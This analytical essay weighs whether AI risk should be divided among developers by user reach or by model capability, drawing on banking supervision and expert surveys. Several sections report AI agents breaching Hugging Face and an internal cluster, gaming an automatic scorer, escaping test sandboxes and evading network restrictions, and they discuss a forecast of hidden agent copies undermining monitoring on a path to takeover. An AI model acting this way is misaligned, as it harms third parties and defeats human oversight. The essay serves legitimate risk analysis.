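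OpenAI's own rules now use capability in a similar way. The company requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI has evidently concluded that a sufficiently capable model needs monitoring even when customers have no access to it.

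Above the threshold, capability is a less reliable guide to hazard, which also depends on *propensity*, or how readily a model does something harmful when it can. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model continued after identifying its target as real, while the newest stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, but a stronger model could be less hazardous.

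Copies of the same model can also behave differently in the same situation. Around 500 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board did not join the attack, and some called it unethical in their written reasoning.

Misalignment risk also depends heavily on the task. Of the 898 ExploitGym exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the attack. These made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a previously solved one. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on apparently impossible tasks, and that some tried increasingly risky approaches as they continued. A developer that gives its agents long and possibly unsolvable problems may carry more risk than one that gives an equally capable model easier work.

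Differences between tests can be even larger. Anthropic's review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. Mills reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its testing environment in 1.5 percent of runs of another test, about 350 times as often. That test was adversarial, and the model couldn't complete the task without escaping. The two figures also count different things, since an attempt to escape is not a break-in at another company. But a factor of 350 is slightly larger than the ratio of Harbour's running copies to Summit's, so an analyst who took Harbour's hazard from one kind of test and Summit's from the other could reverse their order.

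Outsiders currently have little chance of measuring these rates. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require letting researchers run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred. Without such access, an analyst has to assume a range of hazards and check whether the ranking of developers changes within it.

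### Small incidents and catastrophic risk

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and they may not be good evidence about catastrophes. The agents obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. Most of the tens of thousands of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating in September had caused no known real-world harm. Some came from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave.

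Some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face attack as a one-off caused by unusual testing. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual product safeguards or its monitoring of written reasoning. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, much of the risk came from weak precautions around a test, which a company can fix without making its models less capable.

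The incident was not well contained, though. OpenAI's security monitoring first raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes two other failures. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, a government agency, that OpenAI's agents had breached one of its websites. On 20 September, after OpenAI had announced stronger controls, a model in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. A person acknowledged the alert within about 18 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the training run continued for another two and a half hours.

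The agents' aims may also have limited the harm. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the independent investigators, gives her personal view that the agents put little effort into hiding from people because they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. She thinks that within about six months, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Those copies could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as the company trained them. In her view, the attack was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to an AI takeover.

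Nobody has a scale for measuring that distance, and Cotra's forecast depends on capabilities continuing to rise extremely fast. But her concern applies even if the July attack did little damage. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) similarly reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent such incidents as agents improve.

An analyst can sometimes estimate developers' shares of catastrophic risk without knowing how often an incident becomes a catastrophe. Suppose two developers, Summit and Harbour, have 30 and 10 serious incidents a year, and each incident has the same small chance of becoming a catastrophe. Summit has three-quarters of their combined risk whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. But if Summit's stronger monitoring makes each of its incidents a third as likely as Harbour's to become a catastrophe,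 the two developers have equal shares.

The doubts about small incidents therefore matter most if the chance of escalation differs between developers, or if catastrophes can occur without small incidents first. Cotra's scenario begins with agents inside an AI company, so its likelihood depends on how capable the company's internal models are and what access they have. The risk from a dangerous fault hidden in millions of customers' agents would depend much more on deployment reach. Public evidence is currently better for the internal route, but partly because investigators have concentrated on internal tests.

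### Choosing between them

The better basis depends on whether a model needs an uncommon ability to cause the harm. Flattery and most bad advice don't require one, so deployment reach is the better basis for them. It is preferably measured by time or number of sessions and adjusted for any known difference in how often the models go wrong. For break-ins and loss of control, the analyst should include only models with the necessary ability and divide the risk according to their hazard, number of running copies and permissions. If nobody will disclose the number of copies, the capability of each developer's best model, released or not, is a better substitute than the developer's number of customers.

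Each group of model copies a developer runs needs its own hazard estimate, whether or not the model has been released. Counting only released models is the most obvious error, because it would have assigned no risk to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Applying the hazard of a developer's best model to everything it runs errs in the other direction. If Harbour secretly had a much stronger model and ran 1,000 copies of it, treating all 10 million public sessions as equally dangerous would overstate the relevant exposure about ten thousandfold.

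Disclosed incidents are a particularly misleading basis because their number depends on how hard each developer looks. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs, among which it found the six it disclosed. A developer that never checks its records could have had just as many break-ins and report none.

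## Choosing a basis for structural risk

Structural risk includes three different harms. A payment company may stop working because its AI supplier has gone offline. Hundreds of lenders may turn down the same sound borrower because their models share a blind spot. Competition may also lead a developer to cut its safety tests short when a rival is about to release something better, and lead other companies to hand decisions to AI. Deployment reach is the natural starting point for apportioning the first two harms, though each needs a different measure of reach. The case for using frontier capability is strongest for the race between developers.

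### How supervisors score banks

Bank supervisors already have a method for deciding which firms a system depends on most. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks by how much damage their failure would do. Its *Global systemically important banks* sets out five categories, each worth 20 percent of the score: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, substitutability (how hard the bank's services are to replace) and complexity.

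The five categories contain thirteen indicators, with one to four in each, and the Committee uses every indicator as a basis for proportional division. For each indicator, it divides the bank's amount by the total for all banks in a sample built around the 75 largest. A bank with 3 percent of the total gets 300 basis points. The bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores. A bank that scores above 130 basis points must be able to absorb larger losses than other banks, and the requirements become stricter with each further band of 100 points.

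| Category | Bank indicators | Counterpart for an AI developer | Where the analogy is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Work done by its models, in hours or requests | Trivial and vital use count the same |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | Use outside the developer's home country | One government can cut off a model everywhere |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and debts within the financial system, and securities issued | Other companies' products that run on its models | Losses spread through debts between banks, but through outages and bad output from a model |
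| Substitutability | Custody, payments, underwriting, trading volume | Critical tasks for which customers have no tested replacement | Market share is only a rough guide to this |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets, trading securities | Agents and tools connected to its models | Nobody has to unwind a model's contracts before switching it off |

Suppose a developer's shares in the five categories are 40, 35, 25, 50 and 10 percent, where the 50 percent is for substitutability. Its overall share is the average, 32 percent. The Committee caps the substitutability score at 500 basis points, or 5 percent, because it found in 2013 that this category affected banks dominant in payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended. The same cap would reduce the developer's overall share to 23 percent. Copying the cap would be a mistake for AI, because the developers whose failure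 would do the most harm are those whose customers have no alternative.

The bank score also deliberately leaves out the likelihood of failure. If one developer scores 300 basis points and another scores 100, but the second is three times as likely to fail, the two account for equal expected harm. An analyst who uses the score as a risk share assumes that all developers are equally likely to fail.

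The remedy for banks doesn't carry over to AI developers either. Extra capital lets a bank absorb losses, but extra capital at Anthropic wouldn't help a hospital check prescriptions while Claude is offline. The scores are also relative. The BIS (Bank for International Settlements) notes that a correction to one bank's data changes every bank's score, because each bank's figures are part of the total. If every hospital doubled its reliance on AI in the same proportions, no developer's score would change, although a failure would do much more damage. The scores are therefore acceptable for dividing a levy among developers, but they can't be used to set its total size.

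Lastly, the method needs data that AI developers, unlike banks above a certain size, don't have to publish. Even Anthropic's customer figures measure only spending.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering the company to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the model. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (2026). Customers unexpectedly had to manage without Fable 5 for 19 days, until it returned with a new safety filter and a temporary limit on use, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*.

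The order suspending Fable 5 was probably less disruptive than one would expect from the number of users. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but customers had used it for only a few days, and Anthropic withdrew only its newest models, so most people could return to whatever they had been using the week before. The same order a year later, after companies had rebuilt their software around the model, could have done far more damage. Organisations that used Mythos 5 for security work probably had fewer alternatives even in June.

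Fable 5 also came back with new safeguards. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, reported that the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 because the safeguards kept passing tasks to the older Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK cautions that nobody has independently verified these results. If they are roughly right, a company with a debugging tool built on Fable 5 would have faced a second failure the day service was restored, and a record of outages would not have included it.

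How much harm an interruption does depends on how long it lasts and how quickly customers can switch. A simple measure is the number of hours that customers spend without a working model:

lost hours = number of customers × the shorter of (time to switch, length of interruption)

Suppose Harbour, besides its billion users, supplies 1,000 organisations that can switch to another model within an hour. Summit's forty customers chose it because no other model could do the work, and they would need 30 days to rebuild their systems around a weaker one.

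| Length of interruption | Hours lost by Harbour's customers | Hours lost by Summit's customers | Summit's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1,000 | 80 | 7% |
| 25 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 19 days | 1,000 | 18,240 | 95% |

*Invented figures. Both developers suffer an interruption of the same length.*

The number of customers is therefore a reasonable basis for brief outages, but in long ones, how easily customers can switch to another model matters most. An hour without a model also harms some customers much more than others, so the hours lost should be weighted by how critical the work is.

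Capability affects this risk because a large lead over other models makes a developer harder to replace, as with Summit. It may also make an interruption more likely, since the US government acted against Anthropic's two strongest models over national security and would have had little reason to act against mediocre ones. One order is very little evidence, but it suggests that the calculation could include both reach, to estimate the damage from an interruption, and capability, to help estimate its probability.

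Open-weight models are different again. A bank that has downloaded one can go on running it whatever happens to the developer, so the developer should get almost none of the risk of supplier failure. (If the bank rents computers from a cloud company to run the model, the cloud company is the supplier that can fail.)

### Financial authorities on dependence

Financial authorities have studied this dependence more closely than most other regulators. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, proposed examining how critical an AI service is, how concentrated its suppliers are, how easily firms can replace it, and how important the affected firms are to the financial system. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests estimates of switching costs and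 switching time as indicators. But it found little evidence that authorities were assessing substitutability in depth. Most sent surveys to firms, but generally not to the AI suppliers.

Surveys by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority provide some of the best figures. Outside suppliers implemented 33 percent of AI uses in British financial firms in 2024, up from 17 percent in 2022. The three most frequently named model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of mentions, up from 18 percent. This shows rising concentration, but a frequently named supplier isn't necessarily one that firms depend on heavily. Firms considered only about 16 percent of the uses implemented by outside suppliers highly material to their business.

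Outages provide more direct evidence. The FSB cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. Investors evidently used the chatbot enough for its outages to show up in market data, even though few banks would have listed it as a critical supplier.

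The warnings became stronger in 2026. In June the FSB published draft guidance for consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to the law firm Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, the guidance covers how firms should manage concentration among suppliers and keep operating if one fails, but the FSB does not intend it as an international standard. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes his call to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

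The European Central Bank also said in November that institutions may share a risk even if they use the same technology for different tasks, as reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). One bank might use a model to detect fraud and another might use it to score loans, and checking each task separately would show no concentration. The ECB's research also recommends better data and stronger oversight of critical suppliers.

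These concerns are a much stronger reason to apportion the risk of supplier failure by integration than by user numbers. A threshold based on users, such as the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, could miss a supplier that a few dozen large banks all rely on.

### When different models make the same mistake

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same model. For example, a job applicant whom one employer's software unfairly rejects can normally apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses that software, the applicant may be rejected everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that monoculture can also harm employers. Peng and Garg argue that it can help applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with offers have more to choose from.

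Different developers' models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several of them helps with the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to a second set of 14,042. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer an average of 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second. If models chose among the wrong answers at random, the rates would be 13 percent and 33 percent.

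After adjustment for accuracy and other differences, models from the same company agreed only about 7 percentage points more on the first set and 2 on the second. Accuracy mattered at least as much on the second set, where more accurate models shared more of their errors even when different companies had built them. A bank that replaces one leading model with another may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

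Better models make fewer mistakes, which partly offsets this. Suppose a new generation halves the error rate from 10 to 5 percent, while the proportion of errors that all models share rises from 40 to 60 percent. Shared errors then fall from 4 to 3 percent of cases, a drop of only a quarter.

Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the problem somewhat, because their answer keys are sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identifies 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it covers got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 agreed on six more. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test, so the models may have been right in those cases. Some wrong answers are also tempting, and people would choose them too.

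In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten benchmarks, with each model answering every question five times. For each pair, they measured how often both models gave the same wrong answer. They compared this with the amount expected from each model's error rate and, to adjust for tempting answers, from how strongly the other 36 models agreed on wrong answers. A score of zero means no more agreement than expected, and one is the maximum.

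They also measured how differently the models write, using responses to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts. A compression program shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns, so two models' responses compress better together if they share patterns. Pairs with the most similar patterns had an average shared-error score of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for pairs with the most different patterns. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, with average scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at the two extremes.

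Diversity of this kind seems to help, but the relationship is weak (a rank correlation of about −0.22 after adjustment for accuracy and meaning), and even the most different pairs shared more errors than expected. The adjustment is also less suitable for estimating total harm, because if every model gives the same plausible wrong answer, it removes that agreement from the score even though every institution that relies on a model will still make the mistake.

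Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors could affect job applicants by simulating employers that each interview the top quarter of candidates. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, 75 percent would get none. When each employer picked a model at random from those available, around 20 percent still got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job and correctly rejected, but the result is much closer to the single-model case than the number of suppliers would suggest.

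The US Federal Reserve has warned of the same problem in markets, where traders with similar models could all buy or sell together and make price swings worse, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). Some evidence points the other way. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated financial decisions by two types of AI. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely and were prone to something like a bank run, but language models were less prone to runs and their behaviour varied unpredictably. Models' agreement on exam questions may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will make similar financial decisions.

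### Why harm can grow faster than reach

Considering each developer's market share separately understates the risk from errors that models share, because the same mistake can also affect other developers' customers. How much this understates the risk depends on how often the models make the same errors and how harm grows with the number of institutions affected.

The 42 and 60 percent figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they can't be used for this directly. Suppose two models each err in 20 percent of cases, and half of each model's errors are in cases that the other also gets wrong. Both are then wrong in 10 percent of cases. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those, they make the same mistake in 6 percent of all cases, which is 30 percent of each model's errors.

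Some harms become worse for each institution as more institutions are affected at once. If a flawed model leads ten banks to sell the same bond, each sale lowers the price for the other nine. With twenty banks, each loses about twice as much and the total loss is about four times as large, so the harm grows with the square of the number of banks affected.

Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT has 46.4 percent of assistant users, Gemini 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent. Dividing the risk among these three in proportion to their shares of users gives them 55, 33 and 12 percent of it. Dividing it in proportion to the squares of those shares gives 71, 25 and 4 percent, which raises ChatGPT's portion from 4.5 times Claude's to about 20 times.

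Squaring the shares is justified if a failure affects a developer's customers together, each customer's loss grows in proportion to the number of others affected, and different developers' models fail at different times. If a chatbot gives thousands of people bad diet advice, one person's loss doesn't make another's worse, so proportional division is right even though the error is shared. Many harms will fall between these two cases. For those, the shares could be raised to the power of 1.5, which gives 64, 29 and 7 percent.

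The research on correlated errors makes the third condition doubtful. If two developers' models err together, some of the harm comes from their combined customer base, and the Shapley value splits that part equally between them.

| How often another model makes the same error | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 25% | 4% | 1.0 |
| 30% of the time | 63% | 29% | 8% | 1.4 |
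| Always | 55% | 33% | 12% | 2.4 |

*Calculated on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number affected, that each model errs equally often, and that nobody switches. Total harm is relative to the first row.*

As errors become more correlated across models, the total harm rises, but each developer's share of it moves back towards its share of users. When errors are completely shared, the models behave like one large model and the two shares are equal. An analyst who squares the user shares and ignores correlation would therefore set the total too low and the leader's share of the harm too high.

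Supplier failures are more likely to meet the third condition, since one company can go offline while others keep working. Harm can still grow faster than reach because the remaining suppliers have to take over the work. If ChatGPT disappeared, Gemini and Claude together would have to serve more than twice as many users as before. If Claude disappeared, the other two would have to serve only 14 percent more. The Basel Committee counts size for a similar reason, since other banks can't quickly replace the activities of a very large one.

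If each developer could serve a quarter more users than it does now, losing ChatGPT would leave about 44 percent of the three assistants' users without service. Losing Gemini would leave 16 percent without service, and losing Claude would leave nobody. Dividing the risk in proportion to these numbers gives ChatGPT 73 percent, Gemini 27 percent and Claude 0 percent, which is close to the result of squaring. The figure of a quarter is invented, and using a tenth would give 63, 33 and 4 percent. Squaring is a rough approximation here, and real data on spare capacity would be better.

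### Pressure on rivals to hurry

A developer whose own models do no harm can still increase the total risk if its progress makes others test less or release sooner. The case for using capability as the basis is that a leading model threatens other developers' businesses. They no longer have the best product, and each extra month of safety testing leaves them further behind. Summit could have this effect with only forty customers.

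A developer's lead can make rivals hurry only if they believe it exists, so a secret model creates no pressure until news of it gets out. Published benchmark results and the announcement of a restricted model such as Claude Mythos Preview create pressure, and a false rumour might too. For this risk, the analyst should use the capability that rivals believe a developer has, even if its best model is actually stronger or weaker.

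The size of the gap between the leading developers also matters. In Epoch AI's August scores, Anthropic was less than one point ahead of OpenAI. If Anthropic had vanished, the other developers would have faced almost the same pressure from OpenAI, so Anthropic's marginal contribution was small. The Shapley value would divide most of the pressure about equally between the two companies. If one of them pulled far ahead, its share would grow.

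The argument for reach is that companies compete for money at least as much as for benchmark scores. Mint reports that seven large technology companies had more than $2 trillion in guarantees and contract commitments, such as data centre leases and energy supply, in the second quarter of 2026. Smaller AI companies that don't earn enough from customers may struggle to make their payments. A company with such commitments has to hurry when it loses customers, whether to a better model or a cheaper one. On this view, ChatGPT's user numbers and Anthropic's revenue put more pressure on rivals than a point or two on an index.

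There is little evidence for either view. The Uber crash described by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, in which the car's emergency braking had been disabled, is a clear case of competition reducing safety. It involved pressure over how well a product appeared to perform, which fits capability slightly better than deployment reach, but a self-driving test car is very different from a language model.

Researchers could use developers' own records to help settle the question. They could compare how long a developer tested its models before and after a rival took the lead on benchmarks, and before and after the developer lost customers while the benchmark ranking stayed the same. If testing times shrank mainly after a rival took the lead, capability would be the better basis. Until someone does this, visible capability is a reasonable basis for risk from pressure on frontier model development, and revenue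 is a better one for risk from pressure to add AI features to products quickly.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Competition also affects the organisations that use AI. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI agents decide, so each company has a reason to give up some control even if all of them would prefer not to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could end in an existential catastrophe. Economies and governments currently serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people lose influence over these institutions, which may gradually stop serving them.

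Humans could lose influence without a hostile AI and, Kulveit and colleagues argue, without any single transformative advance in capability. If so, apportioning this risk among developers by frontier capability would be a mistake, because ordinary models used in millions of offices could reduce human influence more than the world's strongest model would in a laboratory.

Capability still matters as a precondition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a chain in which greater capability leads to widespread use, AI displaces people from paid work, and they can no longer afford basic necessities. It places much of the risk management late in the chain, in how society adopts AI and provides for people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress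 stalled, the total risk would be smaller, but the developers whose AI is used most would still account for most of it.

The harm also has no single cause. If one developer withdrew, its customers would probably hand the same decisions to another developer's models, so proportional shares are more useful here than marginal contributions.

Ordinary measures of reach would still be misleading, because they count asking AI for advice the same as handing it a decision. EconoTimes, citing Anthropic's own index, reports that automation accounted for 39 percent of task-oriented interactions on Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27 percent in January. Automated tasks can be harmless, such as reformatting a spreadsheet, but the trend is relevant to structural risk.

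A better basis would be the number of important decisions that people leave to a developer's models without checking them. Suppose one developer's models handle 60 percent of important decisions and customers leave 20 percent of those unchecked, while another's handle the remaining 40 percent and customers leave 45 percent unchecked. By this measure, the smaller developer has 60 percent of the risk (18 unchecked decisions in every 100, against 12). Nobody publishes these figures across developers, although the FSB has suggested that authorities monitor how much autonomy AI has in important financial markets.

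Customers can also reduce this risk without using AI less. The FSB's final guidance for financial firms, published in October 2026, calls for clear rules about when an AI agent must ask for human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. If a developer's customers followed those rules and other companies did not, the developer's share of the risk would fall even while its revenue and user numbers grew. That holds only if approvers examine the decisions, which is much harder to measure than whether they clicked a button.

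## Combining the shares and explaining why rankings of developers change

An analyst who has chosen a basis for each kind of risk ends up with three shares for every developer, but a levy or a ranking needs one. To combine them, the analyst weights each share by how much of the total expected harm comes from that kind of risk, and adds the results:

overall share = (w₁ × misuse share) + (w₂ × misalignment share) + (w₃ × structural share)

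The weights are fractions of total expected harm and add up to one. If misuse accounts for 30 percent of all expected harm and a developer has 60 percent of the misuse risk, misuse adds 18 percentage points to that developer's overall share.

The same formula works within a single kind of risk. If everyday fraud and break-ins are equally large harms, a developer with 80 percent of the fraud risk, calculated from reach, and 40 percent of the break-in risk, calculated from capability, would have 60 percent of the misuse risk, the average of the two.

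If the shares for each kind of risk add up to 100 percent, the overall shares do too, so an analyst can use proportional shares for structural risk and Shapley values for misuse.

### An invented example

Suppose that developer A runs a great many agents inside its own company, that other companies have built developer B's models into their important systems, and that developer C is smaller than either. (These developers have no connection with models A, B and C in the misuse example.)

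| | A | B | C | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Misalignment risk | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Structural risk | 10% | 65% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Overall share, first set | 57.5% | 32% | 10.5% | | |
| Overall share, second set | 31.5% | 50% | 18.5% | | |

A is far ahead of B with the first set of weights and far behind with the second, although nothing about the developers has changed. Two analysts could therefore agree on every share in the first three rows and still disagree about which developer accounts for the most risk.

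If the weight of misuse stays at 0.3 and the weight of misalignment is m, the weight of structural risk is 0.7 − m. A's overall share is then 25 + 65m percent, and B's is 54.5 − 45m percent. Their order changes when m is about 0.27, where each has a share of about 42 percent. To rank A and B, the analyst only needs to know whether misalignment accounts for more or less than about 27 percent of expected harm.

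B always ranks above C, because B has the larger share of every kind of risk. An analyst can report an order like this without choosing weights.

### Three rankings of the same developers

Nobody has reliable figures like these for real developers. The available data on users, revenue and released models support only a comparison of where each developer stands on each basis.

| Developer | Rank by users, May 2026 | Rank by revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Rank by best released model, August 2026 |
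|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Google | 2 | – | 5 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Moonshot | – | – | 3 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 4 |
| DeepSeek | below 3 | – | 6 |
| Meta | below 3 | – | 7 |
| xAI | below 3 | – | 8 |

*A dash marks a missing or unsuitable figure. The revenue column compares only two companies. These are ranks on each basis and do not measure risk.*

One reason the columns differ is that users vary much more than capability. ChatGPT has four and a half times as many users as Claude, and at least nine times as many as any assistant with under 5 percent of the market. On Epoch's capability index, only 8.6 points separate first place from eighth. If hazard doubles every five points, the top model is 3.3 times as hazardous per unit of use as the one in eighth place. (If it doubles every point, the factor is nearly 400, so the scores count as close only under the gentler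 conversion.)

Close scores also make the order unstable. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 8.6 points is about seven months of progress, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is about three weeks. A single release could move a developer from the bottom of the column to the top, but is unlikely to bring Anthropic as many users as ChatGPT has. The places from fifth to eighth cover only 0.7 points, well within the error of each score, so their order means very little.

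The last column covers only released models, so including unreleased ones could change it too. If the lead of OpenAI's best internal model over its released model were about three weeks longer than Anthropic's, the two companies would be tied.

Some developers also own platforms that bring them users whether or not their model is the best. Google, which owns Android, ranks second by users but fifth by model capability. Meta could move up several places by users if the count included people who use its assistant inside its other apps. Anthropic has no such platform and sells mainly to companies, which largely explains why it ranks third by users and first by revenue.

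### Multiplying or averaging the two bases

One compromise is to multiply reach by capability, which can make sense for released models because expected harm is hazard multiplied by use. The table below shows the product for the three developers with usable figures for both measures.

| Developer | Users only | Users × raw score | Users × hazard, doubling every 5 points | Users × hazard, doubling every point |
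|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 55% | 56% | 68% | 72% |
| Google | 33% | 32% | 15% | under 1% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 12% | 17% | 28% |

*Calculated from monthly users in May 2026 and Epoch's August scores, as shares of the three developers' total.*

Multiplying by the raw scores changes almost nothing, because all three scores are near 160. Converting the scores into relative hazards first has a much larger effect and puts Anthropic above Google.

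But the product rule assigns no risk to a withheld model, however capable it is, because a model that nobody outside the company uses has a reach of zero.

A minimum value for reach, as in Mehta's formula, avoids the zero, but the analyst's choice of minimum then largely determines the result. If a developer withholds a model that is ten points better than the most widely used one, and hazard doubles every five points, the withheld model is four times as hazardous. If the most widely used model has a reach of 1 and the minimum is 0.01, the withheld model gets about 4 percent of the two models' combined risk. With a minimum of 0.1, it gets about 29 percent.

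A better repair is to replace users with exposure, which includes the copies that a developer runs for its own work.

Averaging also assigns some risk to withheld models, but the weights in an average can be misleading. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to each developer's share of users and its share of the raw capability scores. OpenAI gets 44 percent, Google 33 percent and Anthropic 23 percent, which is the same order as by user share alone. Capability has almost no influence despite having half the weight, because the capability shares range only from 32 to 34 percent, while the user shares range from 12 to 55 percent. Anthropic would overtake Google only if capability had about 93 percent of the weight.

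The scale matters just as much. If the analyst rescales each basis so that the lowest of the three developers scores 0 and the highest scores 1, an equal average puts Anthropic (0.50) well above Google (0.24), even though the data and the stated weights are unchanged.

Statisticians know this problem from *composite indicators*, which combine several measures into one number. The paper *Ratings and Rankings* compares how important an index's makers say each component is with how much that component actually affects the result. In most of the cases it examines, correlations between the components mean that no set of non-negative weights can produce the claimed importance. The paper suggests that index makers consider methods in which a high value on one component can't simply make up for a low value on another.

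Risk shares have an advantage over many such indices because each weight in the combination formula is a fraction of expected harm, so an analyst can be wrong about it. If an index instead averages two bases and gives "capability" a weight of one half, no evidence could show that the weight should have been 0.4, because it doesn't represent a definite quantity.

### Expert judgement as a source of weights

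No one can observe what fraction of future harm will come from misuse, but people who study AI risks can estimate it. The broadest recent attempt is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It is a *Delphi study*, a survey in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 214 experts finishing all three.

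Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For every risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments continue as they are, and then assuming that companies and governments take practical and cost-effective precautions.

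Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity without new precautions, at 3.49 out of 5. Power centralisation scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years.

These scores are no use as weights, because a difference of one level can mean thousands of times as much harm. Level 3 includes harms with 1 to 99 casualties, level 4 goes up to a million deaths, and level 5 covers everything beyond that, including threats to humanity's existence. Treating 3.49 and 3.44 as quantities of harm would give two risks almost the same weight even if one were far worse.

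The probabilities of catastrophe are a more promising basis for the weights. Without new precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.0 percent from weapons and cyberattacks, 16.6 percent from competition and 18.0 percent from power centralisation. The figure for misalignment works out to about 17 percent, because they estimated that precautions would lower it by 8 points to 9 percent. An analyst who cares only about catastrophes, and assumes that they are all equally bad, could use these probabilities to set the weights. The table applies them to developers A, B and C.

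| Categories the analyst counts | Weights for misuse, misalignment and structural risk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks, misalignment, competition | 38%, 31%, 30% | 49% | 38% | 13% |
| The same, plus power centralisation | 29%, 23%, 48% | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| All of these, plus dangerous capabilities as misuse | 45%, 18%, 37% | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| All of these, plus dangerous capabilities as misalignment | 22%, 41%, 37% | 48% | 39% | 13% |

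*The shares of A, B and C are invented. Some weights do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.*

B overtakes A when power centralisation counts as a structural risk, and A regains the lead when dangerous capabilities count as well. The experts' answers are the same in every row. The order in each row doesn't change if we use their figures for a world with precautions, so here the grouping of risks affects the ranking more than the choice of scenario does.

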